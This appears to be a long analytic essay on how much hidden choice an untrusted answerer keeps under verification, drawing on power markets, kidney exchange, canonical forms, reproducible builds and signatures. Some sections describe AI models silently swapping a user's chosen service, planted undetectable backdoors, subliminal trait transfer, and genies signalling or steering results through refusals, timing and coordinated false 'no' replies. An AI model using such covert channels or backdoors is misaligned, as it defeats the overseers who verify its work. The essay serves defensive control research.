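For software that strangers can reach over the internet, Gwern seems to be right that an ordinary valid answer is often unsafe. The benchmarks are weaker evidence about Fischer's claim. They measure flaws that any competent attacker could use, and people already defend against such attackers by, for example, isolating servers or fixing reported flaws. No benchmark measures how often a working program serves the secret aims of the system that wrote it. The figures also come from programs that language models tend to write, and the shares may differ greatly among all valid programs, so a random draw from the whole valid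 set could be safer or much worse.

### Preferences that nobody may have intended

Even when every valid answer is safe, the choice among them can decide who gets paid, as when an electricity grid has several almost equally cheap ways to run its power stations. Something similar happens when a program needs an outside service and the user doesn't specify one.

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Hand*, studied which companies' services language models choose when they write code. They tested seven models from the 2024 generation on 17,014 prompts covering 30 kinds of application. When the models wrote programs from scratch, their choices were highly concentrated. In speech recognition, 98.6 per cent of DeepSeek-V2.5's programs used Google's service. In cloud hosting, more than 30 per cent of the seven models' programs used Amazon, which had 32 per cent of the market, but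 only 2 per cent used Microsoft's Azure, which had 23 per cent.

When Zhang and colleagues gave the models existing code to debug, translate or extend, the models sometimes replaced the service the user had already chosen with another company's without being asked. This happened in 11,582 of 571,057 responses, about 2 per cent. The rate was highest when the task was to debug or translate code, which often involves rewriting it. In a human test, 87 per cent of participants didn't notice the replacement and accepted the code.

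Suppose five services would suit an application and a model is equally likely to choose each by default. Always choosing the same one takes only about 2.3 bits of selection per program, but a popular model makes that choice for a great many users.

Zhang and colleagues couldn't determine where the preferences came from, because they had no access to the models' training data. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash preferred Google in 8 of the 15 applications where Google, Amazon and Microsoft all had a service. Google might have arranged this, or the training data might have contained many good examples of code for Google's services. Meta's Llama 3.1 also preferred Google to Amazon, although Meta had no obvious reason to promote a competitor. Newer models may have different preferences.

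Asking the models to be fair and objective did not significantly change the concentration. Telling them to keep the user's chosen service reduced how often they replaced it by about 20 percentage points on average, on a set of prompts that included many known cases of replacement. This instruction is a small example of a more complete specification, and it works only if the user already knows which service to ask for.

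*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) examined choices that affect a conclusion instead of a purchase. The researchers gave AI systems the same data and the same hypothesis, and each system designed and ran its own statistical analysis. This involves many decisions with more than one defensible option, such as which records to exclude and which other factors to adjust for. The analyses often disagreed about whether the data supported the hypothesis, and the pattern of conclusions shifted with the language model and the persona assigned in its prompt. The shifts remained after the researchers excluded analyses that a separate AI system had screened out for faulty methods.

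Differences between models can arise unintentionally, but a person can choose a persona to get a particular result. The study shows that such steering is possible. It doesn't show that an AI system would steer an analysis towards a hidden aim of its own, and passing the screening means only that another AI system found no serious fault.

An answer can influence a reader even when it seems to contain no information. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) prompted one language model, the teacher, to favour owls and then had it write lists of numbers. They removed every response that wasn't a plain list in the required format, then trained another copy of the same underlying model, the student, on the remaining lists. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12 per cent of the time before this training and about 60 per cent of the time afterwards.

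More harmful traits also passed through the filter. The researchers trained a teacher to write insecure code, which made it hostile in other ways too. Its lists made its student more likely to give harmful answers, even after the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. Cloud and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, if the student and teacher started out the same, a small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs will not move the student away from the teacher.

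The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and the student came from different underlying models, so there is little reason to think the lists would affect a human reader. The experiment also doesn't show that a teacher can choose its numbers to pass on a trait deliberately. But it does mean that a company training one model on another's checked answers may also pass on traits that the checks can't detect.

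### Steering on purpose

The worry that an authority might pick numbers with a trapdoor also applies to elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects much internet traffic and uses a curve defined by a few large constants. To reassure users, standards bodies derive the constants from a familiar source, for example by hashing the digits of π.

Bernstein, Chou and colleagues (2015), in *How to Manipulate Curve Standards*, calculated how much freedom this leaves. They assumed an attacker knows of a secret weakness affecting a small share of curves. The attacker can start from π, e or the cosine of 1, and choose among several hash functions and several ways to turn the result into a curve. Each combination looks natural by itself, and the attacker publishes only the one that leads to a weak curve.

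Under a plausible reading of the rules behind the Brainpool curves, a widely used European set, the attacker could produce a curve with a weakness that affects one curve in a million, which amounts to about 20 bits of selection. Under the stricter rules that Microsoft researchers had proposed, the attacker could still produce one with a weakness that affects one curve in a hundred thousand, or about 17 bits. To demonstrate this, the team produced a curve whose derivation looks innocent but whose constants contain the hexadecimal string BADA55. The work is usually known by that name.

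The study quantifies how much an interested party can gain by choosing the rule, even if everybody can check that the party followed it. The calculations assume a hypothetical weakness, and the study doesn't show that anybody rigged a real standard.

Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir (2022) proved a stronger result in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. Suppose a bank pays a contractor to train a model that decides loan applications, and the bank tests the model's accuracy before accepting it. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest contractor can supply a model that is as accurate as an honestly trained one but contains a backdoor. Anyone with a secret key can then slightly change almost any application to get the decision they want. No efficient test limited to submitting applications and reading the decisions can find an application on which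 the backdoored model and the honestly trained one differ.

For certain training methods, the bank can't detect the backdoor even if it inspects the entire model and the training data. This stronger result covers some fairly simple kinds of model, and the proof doesn't extend to large language models. The theorem shows that a malicious trainer could plant such a backdoor, but gives no estimate of how often anyone does. For the models it covers, the bank can't rule out a backdoor by testing accuracy, however many cases it tries.

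Fischer's side of the dispute looks strongest on backdoors. One commenter asked him how anybody could show that AI tools hadn't added a backdoor that depends on an obscure fault in a compiler or a chip. Fischer replied that his scheme was meant for this kind of problem, because such backdoors should be very rare among valid implementations. Random constraints could therefore help even when no test can find a backdoor.

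The constraints would still have to remove every version of the backdoored model, as with a dangerous program whose instructions can be rearranged. If every 256-bit key produced a different backdoored model, the verifier would need more than 256 parity constraints, and an honest contractor would have to train a model that met them all.

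## Near-optimal answers and ties in optimization

Even when a verifier requires the best answer, such as the cheapest schedule or the largest set of transplants, several answers may tie, and the answerer can choose among them. On large problems, proving that an answer is the best can take too long, so verifiers accept any valid answer that is provably close to the best. The approximation slack is the gap between the best possible score and the worst score the verifier accepts, and the answerer can choose any valid answer within it.

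### The optimality gap

Many planning problems combine quantities that vary smoothly, such as a power station's output, with yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to switch it on. Programs that solve these "mixed-integer" problems usually divide the possible answers into groups, calculate a lower bound on the cost of the answers in each group, and discard groups that can't improve on the best answer so far. As it runs, the solver keeps its best answer, with cost z, and a lower bound L on the cost of every possible answer.

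Eldridge, O'Neill and Hobbs (2020), in *Near-Optimal Scheduling in Day-Ahead Markets*, distinguish two gaps for a solution with cost z. The optimality gap is z − z\*, where z\* is the true lowest cost. The MIP gap is z − L, where L is the solver's lower bound on z\*, and it can be larger because L may be below z\*. Until the solver finishes, it can calculate only the MIP gap, so tolerances apply to that gap, usually as a percentage.

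Suppose a town needs 310 megawatt-hours (MWh) of electricity in one hour and has four generators with different owners:

| Generator | Possible output (MWh) | Cost per MWh |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0 to 200 | £20 |
| North | 0 or exactly 100 | £30.00 |
| South | 0 or exactly 100 | £30.01 |
| Peaker | 0 to 50 | £50 |

The cheapest schedule uses all of Base and North, plus 10 MWh from Peaker, and costs £7,500. Using South instead of North costs £7,501. Every generator receives the same price, £50 per MWh, because one more MWh would have to come from Peaker. At that price, North makes a profit of £2,000 if it runs, and South makes £1,999 if it runs instead. Choosing South over North therefore raises the town's cost by £1 and moves about £2,000 in profit from North's owner to South's.

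If the solver has proved that no schedule costs less than £7,495, the schedule with South has a MIP gap of £6, or 0.08 per cent, and passes a tolerance of 0.1 per cent. A hostile solver could find the cheaper schedule, withhold it, and stop improving the bound as soon as South's schedule passes. If North and South both cost exactly £30, the two schedules would tie, and even a tolerance of zero would leave the solver one bit of choice.

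### Electricity markets

In much of the United States, a grid operator collects offers from generators a day ahead and solves a much larger version of this problem, known as unit commitment. When one company owned all the power stations, a near-optimal schedule raised its costs only slightly. With separate owners, the choice of schedule also affects who earns money.

In *Equity and efficiency of unit commitment in competitive electricity markets* (1997), Johnson, Oren and Svoboda simulated 17 generating units with data from a Californian utility. They found that individual units could earn very different amounts under schedules with almost the same total cost. In a conference paper, *Volatility of unit commitment in competitive electricity markets* (1997), Oren, Svoboda and Johnson found that the effects were especially bad for generators that often set the price.

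Solvers later got much closer to the optimum. Sioshansi, O'Neill and Oren (2008), in *Economic Consequences of Alternative Solution Methods for Centralized Unit Commitment*, tested whether this solved the problem, using the offers of 276 generators in New England. In a simplified model, the solver's first schedule was within 0.005 per cent of the lowest cost, but it set a price of $114.95 per MWh in an hour for which the optimal schedule set $59.72. The optimal schedule also treated two generators with identical offers alike, while all five schedules the solver found before it treated them differently.

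In the full model, the solver went through 38 schedules before reaching the best one, which produced a total benefit of about $10.87 million. The table groups those schedules by tolerance and shows changes relative to the best schedule. A generator's surplus is its revenue minus the costs in its offer.

| Tolerance | Schedules within it | Largest average change in surplus per MWh | Largest change for one generator per MWh |
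|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37 | $0.76 | $5.61 |
| 0.1% | 21 | $0.27 | $5.61 |
| 0.01% | 12 | $0.26 | $4.35 |
| 0.001% | 3 | $0.24 | $0.99 |

These are only the schedules the solver found, and many more may exist. Schedules closer to the optimum didn't reliably change surpluses less. A schedule $13,987 short of the best total changed them by an average of $0.04 per MWh, while the average change was $0.26 for one only $111 short.

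Sioshansi and Tignor (2012), in *Do Centrally Committed Electricity Markets Provide Useful Price Signals?*, simulated a year in New England at several tolerances and found that generators' gains and losses often don't cancel out over time. One generator earned $8.1 million under optimal schedules, $7.3 million with a tolerance of 1 per cent, and $13.9 million with a tolerance of 0.01 per cent. Another lost over $234,000 in a single day, mainly because the price in one hour was $60 instead of $502. But 105 of the 276 generators either never ran or ran identically throughout. Flexible generators, like those that run only when demand is high, tended to have the largest swings.

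Sioshansi and Tignor reused one day's offers for the whole year, so the figures don't show what any real company earned. Their solver also wasn't designed to favour anyone. A solver designed to favour the first generator could have given it at least $5.8 million extra in the simulated year, with every daily schedule passing a 0.01 per cent check.

### What market operators do about it

Operators generally stop the solver once the gap is small enough or time runs out. MISO, which runs a large grid in the central United States, required a gap of at most 0.1 per cent and allowed 1,200 seconds, according to slides published by the US energy regulator (FERC, 2020). A small percentage of cases ended with large gaps. MISO has since been replacing this software, according to RTO Insider's *market clearing engine* news page, so the settings may have changed.

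Most operators also pay the shortfall when a generator's revenue doesn't cover the costs in its offer. These "make-whole" payments nearly eliminated the differences between near-optimal schedules in Sioshansi and colleagues' simplified model, but the differences in the table remained despite them. The payments can also encourage generators to distort their offers. Eldridge and colleagues cite a case in California that led to a $410 million settlement with JP Morgan.

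Changing how the market sets prices is more promising. Eldridge and colleagues give an example with five identical generators that each produce 25 MWh at $15 per MWh. The market needs only four, so five schedules tie. Standard pricing sets the price at $25 per MWh, so each generator that runs makes a $250 profit and the fifth makes nothing. Another method calculates prices as if generators could be partly switched on, including those the schedule leaves off. The price is then $15, and all five make zero profit whether they run or not.

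In four tests based on PJM, a large grid in the eastern United States, the average difference in payments between near-optimal and best-known schedules was 0.80 per cent of system cost under standard pricing and 0.01 per cent under a version of this method. In 12 tests on a smaller system, the difference fell from 10.1 to 0.12 per cent. A partial version, which applies the method only to generators that the schedule switches on, raised the difference on the smaller system to 25.1 per cent. MISO's pricing at the time resembled the partial version.

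Better pricing leaves the solver with just as many schedules to choose from, but makes the choice matter much less to the generators' owners. It doesn't help people who care about the schedule for other reasons, such as residents who live next to a generator.

Operators could also let generator owners decide when to run their plants. Sioshansi, Oren and O'Neill (2011) argue that this would avoid some of the unfairness of central scheduling but would be less efficient, because nobody would coordinate the plants.

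### Kidney exchange

Some patients who need a kidney have a willing donor whose kidney is incompatible. In a kidney exchange, two or three such pairs swap donors. Suppose pair Q could swap with either pair P or pair R. Either swap produces two transplants, so maximising the number of transplants doesn't determine whether P or R is chosen.

In *Optimizing for Fairness in Generalized Kidney Exchange*, Chang, Khare and Shmoys (2026) observe that the solver's "whims" settle such ties. They propose a lottery over the largest sets of transplants, with odds that make the worst-off patient's chance as high as possible, then the next worst-off patient's, and so on. In the example, P and R would each have a 50 per cent chance.

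They tested the lottery on 25 groups of 200 pairs from the records of a US exchange programme, with ten donors without a paired patient in each group. Some patients whom the ordinary solver almost never included had about a one in five chance of being included under the lottery. Calculating the lottery for one group took about ten seconds on a laptop.

Shuffling the order of the variables and constraints before running the ordinary solver worked nearly as well. This is an easy way to correct a solver's accidental biases, but a hostile solver could still recognise patients from their medical compatibility and favour particular ones. The lottery gives better protection if the programme draws the winner itself. The programme would still need proof that the odds are the fairest possible, because the solver could otherwise leave out sets that include a particular patient.

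Fairness itself can have several definitions. For exchanges between two pairs, Roth, Sönmez and Ünver showed in 2005 that a single lottery is best by all the usual measures. This can fail when three pairs can swap. In an example from Chang and colleagues, patient 2 can take part in a two-way swap with patient 1 or a three-way swap with patients 3 and 4:

| Aim | Chance for patient 1 | Chance for patients 3 and 4 | Average number of transplants |
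|---|---|---|---|
| Most transplants | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Highest product of everyone's chances | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2.67 |
| Best chance for the worst-off | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2.5 |

*Fairness-aware kidney exchange and kidney paired donation* (2025) proposes another criterion, which balances chances within protected groups among patients who are similarly hard to match.

### Ways to break ties

The simplest remedy is a second objective that applies only among answers that tie on the first. For example, an operator could choose the schedule with the lowest emissions from among the cheapest ones. Ties may still remain. When Chang and colleagues required the fewest possible three-way swaps among the largest sets of transplants, the fairest lottery hardly changed, which suggests that much of the choice remained. A final rule such as dictionary order would settle any remaining ties, but the answerer would have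 to prove that its answer is best at every stage.

A tolerance on the first objective also makes the second unreliable. Suppose that in the town's schedule, South is cleaner than North but costs £1 more. North should run if the rule is to choose the cheapest schedule and break ties by cleanliness, but South should run if the rule is to choose the cleanest schedule within 0.1 per cent of the lowest cost. The second rule can work, but the verifier needs the lowest cost to determine which schedules are eligible.

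The verifier could instead add small random amounts to the costs, much like the random weights in the isolation lemma. They must be too small to make a worse answer look better. In the simplified New England model, 276 generators over 24 hours require 6,624 on-or-off decisions. If all schedules cost a whole number of dollars, adding less than 1/6,624 of a dollar (about 0.015 cents) per decision changes the total by less than a dollar, so only exact ties are affected. But a schedule costs about $8 million, and a tolerance of 0.1 per cent allows an error of about $8,000, so the random amounts would have no practical effect unless the solver found the exact optimum.

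A third remedy is to add a strictly convex (bowl-shaped) penalty. If two power stations with the same running costs must produce 100 MWh between them, every split costs the same. Adding £0.001 times the sum of the squares of their outputs makes 50 and 50 the only optimal split. Shifting d MWh between the stations from that even split raises the penalty by £0.002d². With a tolerance of £1, d can be as large as 22, so the solver can return any split from about 28 and 72 to 72 and 28. Tightening the tolerance a hundredfold, to 1p, narrows this range only tenfold, with d at most about 2.2.

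This penalty can't break a tie between two identical generators that must each be on or off. If 1 stands for on and 0 for off, squaring changes neither number, so the penalty is the same whichever generator runs.

The analytic centre is the point that maximises the product of the distances to all the limits. For the two power stations, the limits are that neither output can fall below zero, so the product is x × y and the centre is again 50 and 50. Like the penalty, it suits smoothly varying quantities but not on-or-off decisions. The centre also depends on how the problem is written. If the first station's limit is listed twice, the allowed answers stay the same, but the product becomes x × x × y and the centre moves to about 67 and 33.

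### What a tighter tolerance buys

All these methods work better with a tighter tolerance, but tightening it may rule out few answers at first. Suppose a schedule costing £100,000 includes 20 pairs of generators. One generator in each pair must run, and choosing the more expensive one adds £1.

| Tolerance | Extra cost allowed | Acceptable schedules | Discretion (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | £100 | 1,048,576 | 20 |
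| 0.01% | £10 | 616,666 | 19.2 |
| 0.005% | £5 | 21,700 | 14.4 |
| 0.001% | £1 | 21 | 4.4 |
| 0 | £0 | 1 | 0 |

Making the tolerance ten times tighter, from 0.1 to 0.01 per cent, removes less than one bit. The next tenfold reduction removes nearly 15.

A tighter tolerance takes longer to meet because the solver can discard a group of answers only after proving that none of them would improve the result by more than the tolerance. In Eldridge and colleagues' tests, all 12 versions of a system with 96 generators reached a gap below 0.1 per cent within 1,000 seconds, but none reached 0.01 per cent. The solver found the exact optimum for all four PJM cases, though each had about 1,000 generators. A verifier therefore can't predict the time needed from the problem's size alone.

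### Who chooses the second objective

Adding a second objective moves the choice from the solver to whoever writes that objective. In the kidney example, patient 1's chance of a transplant ranges from zero to a half depending on which of the three aims is chosen. Each aim is defensible, so an official who wanted to help a particular patient could pick the aim that most favours that patient and give a respectable reason. The work on elliptic curves found the same kind of freedom in the choice of an innocent-looking rule.

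The official has less room to do this if the rule must be public before anyone knows which patients or generators it will affect. But publishing a rule early helps participants exploit it. If ties go to the generator with the shorter start-up time, owners have a reason to understate their start-up times. A random draw after offers close would avoid this, as long as neither the solver nor the owners could influence the draw.

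## How well canonical forms work in practice

Mathematicians and programmers have long used fixed rules to reduce many equivalent answers to one. The easiest rules to use are those a verifier can apply without help.

### Normal forms

A normal form is a standard way of writing something that has many equivalent descriptions. For example, 6/8, 9/12 and 75/100 are the same number, and its normal form is 3/4, the only version with a positive denominator and no common factor. Euclid's algorithm finds common factors quickly, even in numbers thousands of digits long. A verifier that receives 75/100 can reduce it to 3/4, which erases any message the answerer sent by choosing 75/100 over 6/8.

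The verifier applies the normal-form rule itself, so it doesn't need a proof here. But a normal form only removes the choice between descriptions of the same thing. If the question asks for any fraction between 0.7 and 0.8, the answerer can still choose between 3/4 and 5/7, which are different numbers.

Ordered binary decision diagrams are a normal form for logical formulas and circuits. Each diagram is a flow chart that tests one variable at a time, always in the same order, and ends at "true" or "false". A program reduces the diagram by merging identical parts and deleting any test whose two outcomes lead to the same place. Randal Bryant proved in 1986 that, for a given order of the variables, each logical function has exactly one reduced diagram. "A and B" and "not (not A or not B)" therefore have the same reduced diagram.

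A verifier could remove hidden choices from the answerer's circuit by converting it into a reduced diagram, discarding the original and building a new circuit from the diagram. The new circuit would depend only on what the original computed.

However, the size of the diagram can depend heavily on the order of the variables. Suppose a formula is true when at least one of 20 couples has both members free for dinner. A diagram that tests the couples one after another has 42 nodes. One that tests one member of every couple before any of their partners has about two million, because it has to record which of the first 20 people are free. Finding the best order is NP-hard, and Bryant proved that no order gives small diagrams for multiplying large numbers. Whoever picks the order can make the diagram too large to use but can't change what the circuit computes.

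No algorithm can compute a canonical form for every program, because comparing two canonical forms would then show whether any two programs behave alike, which no algorithm can decide in general.

### Labelling graphs

Wiring diagrams and molecules are both graphs, which consist of points, called vertices, and the connections between them. There are usually many ways to label the vertices. A canonical labelling picks one, so that two graphs with the same structure become identical. Chemists can use this to look up a compound in a database.

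McKay and Piperno (2013), in *Practical graph isomorphism, II*, describe two leading programs for the task, nauty and Traces. Both work roughly like this:

1. Give every vertex the same colour. Then split up any vertices of one colour that have different numbers of neighbours of some colour, and repeat until nothing more splits.
2. If several vertices still share a colour, give one of them a colour of its own and return to the first step. Try this with each vertex in the group, which creates a tree of possibilities.
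3. At the end of each branch, every vertex has its own colour, which serves as its label. Keep the labelled graph that ranks highest under a fixed ordering.

In the chain A–B–C, B has two neighbours and A and C have one each, so the first step separates B from the other two. The program then tries giving A its own colour, and then tries C instead. Both branches end in the same labelled graph, which shows that swapping A and C is a symmetry.

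The programs use such symmetries to skip redundant branches. They also drop a branch once it can no longer produce the highest-ranking graph. Nauty follows one branch to its end before trying the next. Traces compares all the branches level by level, so it can discard more of them early. McKay and Piperno found that nauty was generally faster on small graphs and Traces on most of the difficult ones.

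Skipping branches doesn't change the result, but switching programs or changing the rule for choosing which group to split can. The verifier must therefore fix the program, version and settings in advance, just as it must fix an encoding before using dictionary order.

These programs are very fast on most graphs. *Benchmark Graphs for Practical Graph Isomorphism* (Neuen and Schweitzer, 2017) reports that they easily handle ordinary graphs with tens of thousands of vertices, in time almost proportional to the graph's size. But the paper also gives a quick way to construct graphs that, from about 1,500 vertices, are several orders of magnitude harder than earlier test graphs of similar size.

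In *An exponential lower bound for Individualization-Refinement algorithms for Graph Isomorphism* (2017), Neuen and Schweitzer also proved that some graphs force every program of this type to search an exponentially large tree. These graphs have no symmetries, so looking for symmetries doesn't shorten the search. Ordinary users will rarely encounter such a graph, but a hostile answerer that supplies the graph could choose one to stop the verifier from finding its canonical form.

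Babai (2019), in *Canonical Form for Graphs in Quasipolynomial Time*, outlined a method that puts any graph in canonical form in quasipolynomial time, which grows faster than any fixed power of the number of vertices n but much more slowly than the exponential 2^n. For example, with 1,024 vertices, n^(log₂ n) is 2^100, while 2^n is 2^1024.

Babai already had a quasipolynomial test of whether two graphs match, but it used structures that depended on both graphs, so it couldn't assign a canonical form to one graph alone. The new method needed a way to build those structures from a single graph. The result is mainly of theoretical interest, and practical programs still use the colouring method.

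A verifier that can run nauty doesn't need an answerer to label the graphs. But nauty is complicated, and a bug could make it return the wrong labelling. *A proof system for graph (non)-isomorphism verification* (Banković, Drecun and Marić, 2021) describes a similar program that also produces a proof that its labelling is canonical. A separate checker of about 1,600 lines checks the proof.

With a limit of 60 seconds per graph, Banković and colleagues' program labelled 709 of 1,284 test graphs, while nauty labelled 1,170. The checker accepted the proofs for all 709. During development it had also rejected false proofs, which exposed bugs in the labelling program. The proofs mean that a verifier doesn't have to trust complicated software, but checking them usually took longer than finding the labelling and writing the proof combined, because the researchers kept the checker simple instead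 of making it fast.

*An algorithmic construction of Nullstellensatz certificates for graph automorphism groups* (Drecun, 2026) constructs proofs that a list of symmetries generates all the symmetries of a graph. In one version of the interactive proof for graph isomorphism, a verifier needs this fact to turn any matching into a canonical one. The checker does only simple algebra and doesn't depend on how the solver found the symmetries. It confirmed proofs for 469 of 1,107 graphs with up to 1,000 vertices. The main obstacle was proof length, and the method failed on all 11 random graphs in which every vertex had three neighbours.

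### Reproducible builds

Programmers write source code, and a compiler translates it into a binary, the form a computer runs. Most people download the binary, so they have to trust the machine that built it. Many different binaries can be correct translations of the same source, and a compromised build machine could add a backdoor.

A reproducible build allows the build machine only one valid output, because the same source, tools and settings must produce a bit-for-bit identical binary. Independent builders can then compare their binaries, and a backdoor added by one machine will show up as a difference unless something the builders share, such as the compiler, is also compromised.

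Binaries often differ for innocent reasons. A build may record the date, a folder name or the order in which the computer listed some files. Even a date gives a dishonest builder some discretion. If the build can record any second of the past day, the builder has 86,400 options, or about 16.4 bits. Programmers can remove this variation by using the date of the last source change and sorting file lists.

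Nix is a tool that tightly controls the software and settings used in each build. Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2025), in *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?*, examined more than 709,000 builds of Nix packages from 2017 to 2023. Between 69 and 91 per cent were reproducible, depending on the date, and the share tended to rise over time. Build dates caused about 15 per cent of the failures to reproduce. *Nix* (2026) lists three smaller causes from the same research, and the four together explain at most about a fifth of the failures.

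*Nix* also cites the same team's finding that Nix can recreate the build environment (the tools and settings) for 99.99 per cent of packages. Controlling the environment is therefore not enough to make every binary identical.

Debian, another version of Linux, has higher rates. According to October 2025 figures from Reproducible Builds, a project that tests packages, 96.5 per cent of the 37,686 source packages in Debian 13 were reproducible on the type of processor found in most PCs. Another 823 (2.2 per cent) built but gave different binaries, and most of the rest failed to build. In Debian's development version, 94.9 per cent of packages were reproducible.

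Since 9 May 2026, Debian has blocked packages that fail a reproducibility check from entering its upcoming release, according to It's FOSS's *In a Big Move to Linux Security, Debian Makes Reproducible Builds Mandatory*. Users can also check the packages installed on their computers with a tool that Debian's van Baal-Ilić announced in 2025.

### The xz backdoor

In March 2024 Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that remote logins to a test machine took about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to xz, a compression library included in many versions of Linux. Someone using the name Jia Tan had spent about two years gaining the trust of the project's maintainer, then added a backdoor. The backdoor let anyone with a particular secret key run commands remotely on affected machines.

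The attacker disguised the malicious code as test data. The script that extracted it during the build was in the release archives but not in the public repository, where other programmers would normally review changes.

Reproducible builds would not have caught this backdoor. Honest builders who compiled the release archive with the same tools would all have produced the same backdoored binary, because it correctly translated the source they had. Comparing the archive with the repository would have revealed the extra script, but release archives often contain generated files that the repository lacks, so a difference was not suspicious by itself. The disguised code was in both the archive and the repository, so it would have passed the comparison.

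Reproducible builds remove the freedom of whoever compiles the program, but not of whoever writes the source. If an untrusted AI system writes the source and includes a backdoor, a reproducible build will preserve it.

### Why language models vary at temperature zero

A language model calculates a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The temperature setting controls how much chance affects which token is picked. Even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most probable token, the same prompt often produces different text in practice.

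Part of the reason is that computers round the result of each addition, so the order matters. With three significant figures, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 is 100 if we add from left to right, because each 0.4 is lost in rounding. If we add the two 0.4s first, the total is 101.

Rounding would cause no variation if the additions always happened in the same order. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) describes an explanation from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab for why the order changes. Servers process several users' requests in a batch, and the batch size affects how the chip groups the additions. One user's result can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the text may then diverge.

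*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) reports that the same request can produce different outputs even when a server handles one request at a time. To save work, servers often store their calculations for the beginning of a prompt and reuse them. This changes how many tokens they process at once, which can change the rounding.

### What deterministic inference costs

In September 2025 Thinking Machines proposed making each request's calculations independent of the batch. This makes the output repeatable, but it prevents the chip from using the fastest method for each batch size. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that matrix multiplication ran 63 per cent slower this way. When one of 11 requests on a server needed repeatable output, all 11 had to use the slower method, and the server generated 56 per cent fewer tokens per second.

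The LLM-42 system generates text the fast way, checks it with a repeatable calculation, and corrects any part that differs. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the overhead is roughly proportional to the share of requests that need repeatable output. *CoRun* (2026) argues that servers don't need full independence from the batch, and uses padding and scheduling instead.

Published speed figures may not include every slowdown. *Same Request, Different Answer* notes that speed tests of the deterministic mode in SGLang, a program for running language models, left out the reuse of stored calculations.

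### What a repeated output proves

Repeatable output would let an auditor check a company's claim about which model it used. The auditor would run the claimed model on the same prompt, with the same software and settings, and compare the results. A match is strong evidence that the company didn't edit the answer or secretly use another model. The auditor needs access to the model, and the check takes about as much computation as generating the original answer.

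If outputs aren't exactly repeatable, the auditor has to allow for rounding differences, which gives the company some discretion. Suppose the auditor accepts either token whenever two are almost equally probable. An answer with 20 such choices would have about a million acceptable versions.

Even an exact match doesn't show that the model chose well. A model that always recommends an insecure database will recommend it again when the auditor repeats the request. The company can also try a thousand versions of the prompt and publish only the one that gives the answer it wants, which amounts to about 10 bits of discretion. To prevent this, someone else must set the prompt before the company sees any answers.

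### Signatures with one valid value

A method can produce the same answer every time even when other answers would also pass verification. In a digital signature scheme, a signer combines a message with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the result. Some schemes allow only one valid signature for a given message and public key, while others allow more than one.

In Ed25519, a widely used scheme, each signature depends on a number r. The rules tell the signer to calculate r by hashing the message together with part of the secret key, so an honest signer always gives the same signature for the same message. The signature has two parts. One is R, a point on a curve calculated from r. The other is

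s = r + h × a,

where a is a secret number and h is a hash of R, the public key and the message. The arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime slightly larger than 2^252.

The verifier checks that s is consistent with R, h and the public key. This check passes for any r, so each message has about 2^252 valid signatures, which gives a dishonest signer about 252 bits of discretion. Outsiders can't tell whether the signer calculated r correctly, because checking it requires the secret key. Asking for the signature twice doesn't help, since a dishonest signer can follow a different rule that is just as repeatable. An accomplice who knows the secret scalar a can calculate r as s − h × a and recover an encrypted message of about 31 letters from a single signature.

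BLS signatures, named after Boneh, Lynn and Shacham, have no such r. The signer hashes the message to a point on a curve and multiplies that point by a secret number. The public key determines the secret number, so only one product is correct. Anyone can check the product without the secret number by using an operation called a pairing. As long as the verifier accepts only one way of writing each point, every message has exactly one valid signature.

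A signer that knows the message in advance could still try many keys and publish the one whose signature it prefers. If the key is public before anyone chooses the message, the signer can only give the one valid signature or refuse to sign.

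## Whether an answerer can regain the choice by withholding answers

A signer with only one valid signature to give can still refuse to sign, but the refusal is obvious because every message has a valid signature. With most questions, the verifier can't tell whether an answerer that returns nothing is hiding an answer or never found one. An answerer that claims to have an answer must hand it over, so the verifier can catch a false claim, but it has nothing to check when an answerer claims to have none.

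A commenter on *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* pointed out that a genie with a solution can therefore choose between "yes" and "no".

### Refusal and timing as signals

An answerer that can solve eight questions can choose which to answer in 2^8 = 256 ways, enough to send one letter of text to anyone who sees the record. A commenter on Fischer's scheme wondered whether a system could conquer the world with a kilobyte sent this way, which would take about 8,000 questions. Fischer thought the danger could be much worse if the system tricked people into asking many questions or loosening the constraints.

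An answerer can convey more through timing than by refusing to answer. If the verifier forwards each reply as it arrives, and the answerer can reply at any second within ten minutes, it has 600 options per question, or about 9.2 bits. Even an answerer with no solution has this choice, because it can decide when to give up. Christiano's filter removes the choice of timing by always reporting after exactly ten minutes. The answerer can then convey at most one bit per question, and only when it has a proof.

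### How a false "no" changes the answer

In Christiano's prefix procedure, which builds up an answer from yes-or-no replies, a refusal also affects which answer the user gets. The earlier example had four valid strings: 101, 110, 0010 and 01101. Honest genies lead the user to 101, but a single false "no" when the user asks for a string beginning with 10 leads to 110 instead.

The genies can reach any of the four strings in this way:

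| Final answer | False "no" replies needed | Questions asked | Genies released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | None | 6 | 2 |
| 110 | One, to "beginning with 10?" | 6 | 2 |
| 0010 | One, to "of length 3?" | 8 | 4 |
| 01101 | Two, to "of length 3?" and "of length 4?" | 10 | 3 |

Genies can achieve a lot of selection with a few refusals. Suppose the user knows that the answer has 100 bits, and every 100-bit string is valid. Honest genies produce 100 zeros, and each refusal, a false "no", changes one bit to a 1. With at most one refusal, the genies can reach 101 different strings, or about 6.7 bits of selection. With at most five, they can reach about 79 million, or about 26 bits.

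The genies don't need to communicate to do this. A commenter called jsteinhardt suggested that they could all aim for an obvious target, such as the first proof in dictionary order that contains some harmful message. Each genie works out the target and answers "yes" only if the target fits the question.

### Would a genie sacrifice itself?

The user destroys every genie that fails to produce a proof. Christiano argued that no genie with a proof would withhold it and be destroyed, because the other genies could do nothing for it afterwards. He was willing to let the genies talk freely because he thought they had nothing to offer each other.

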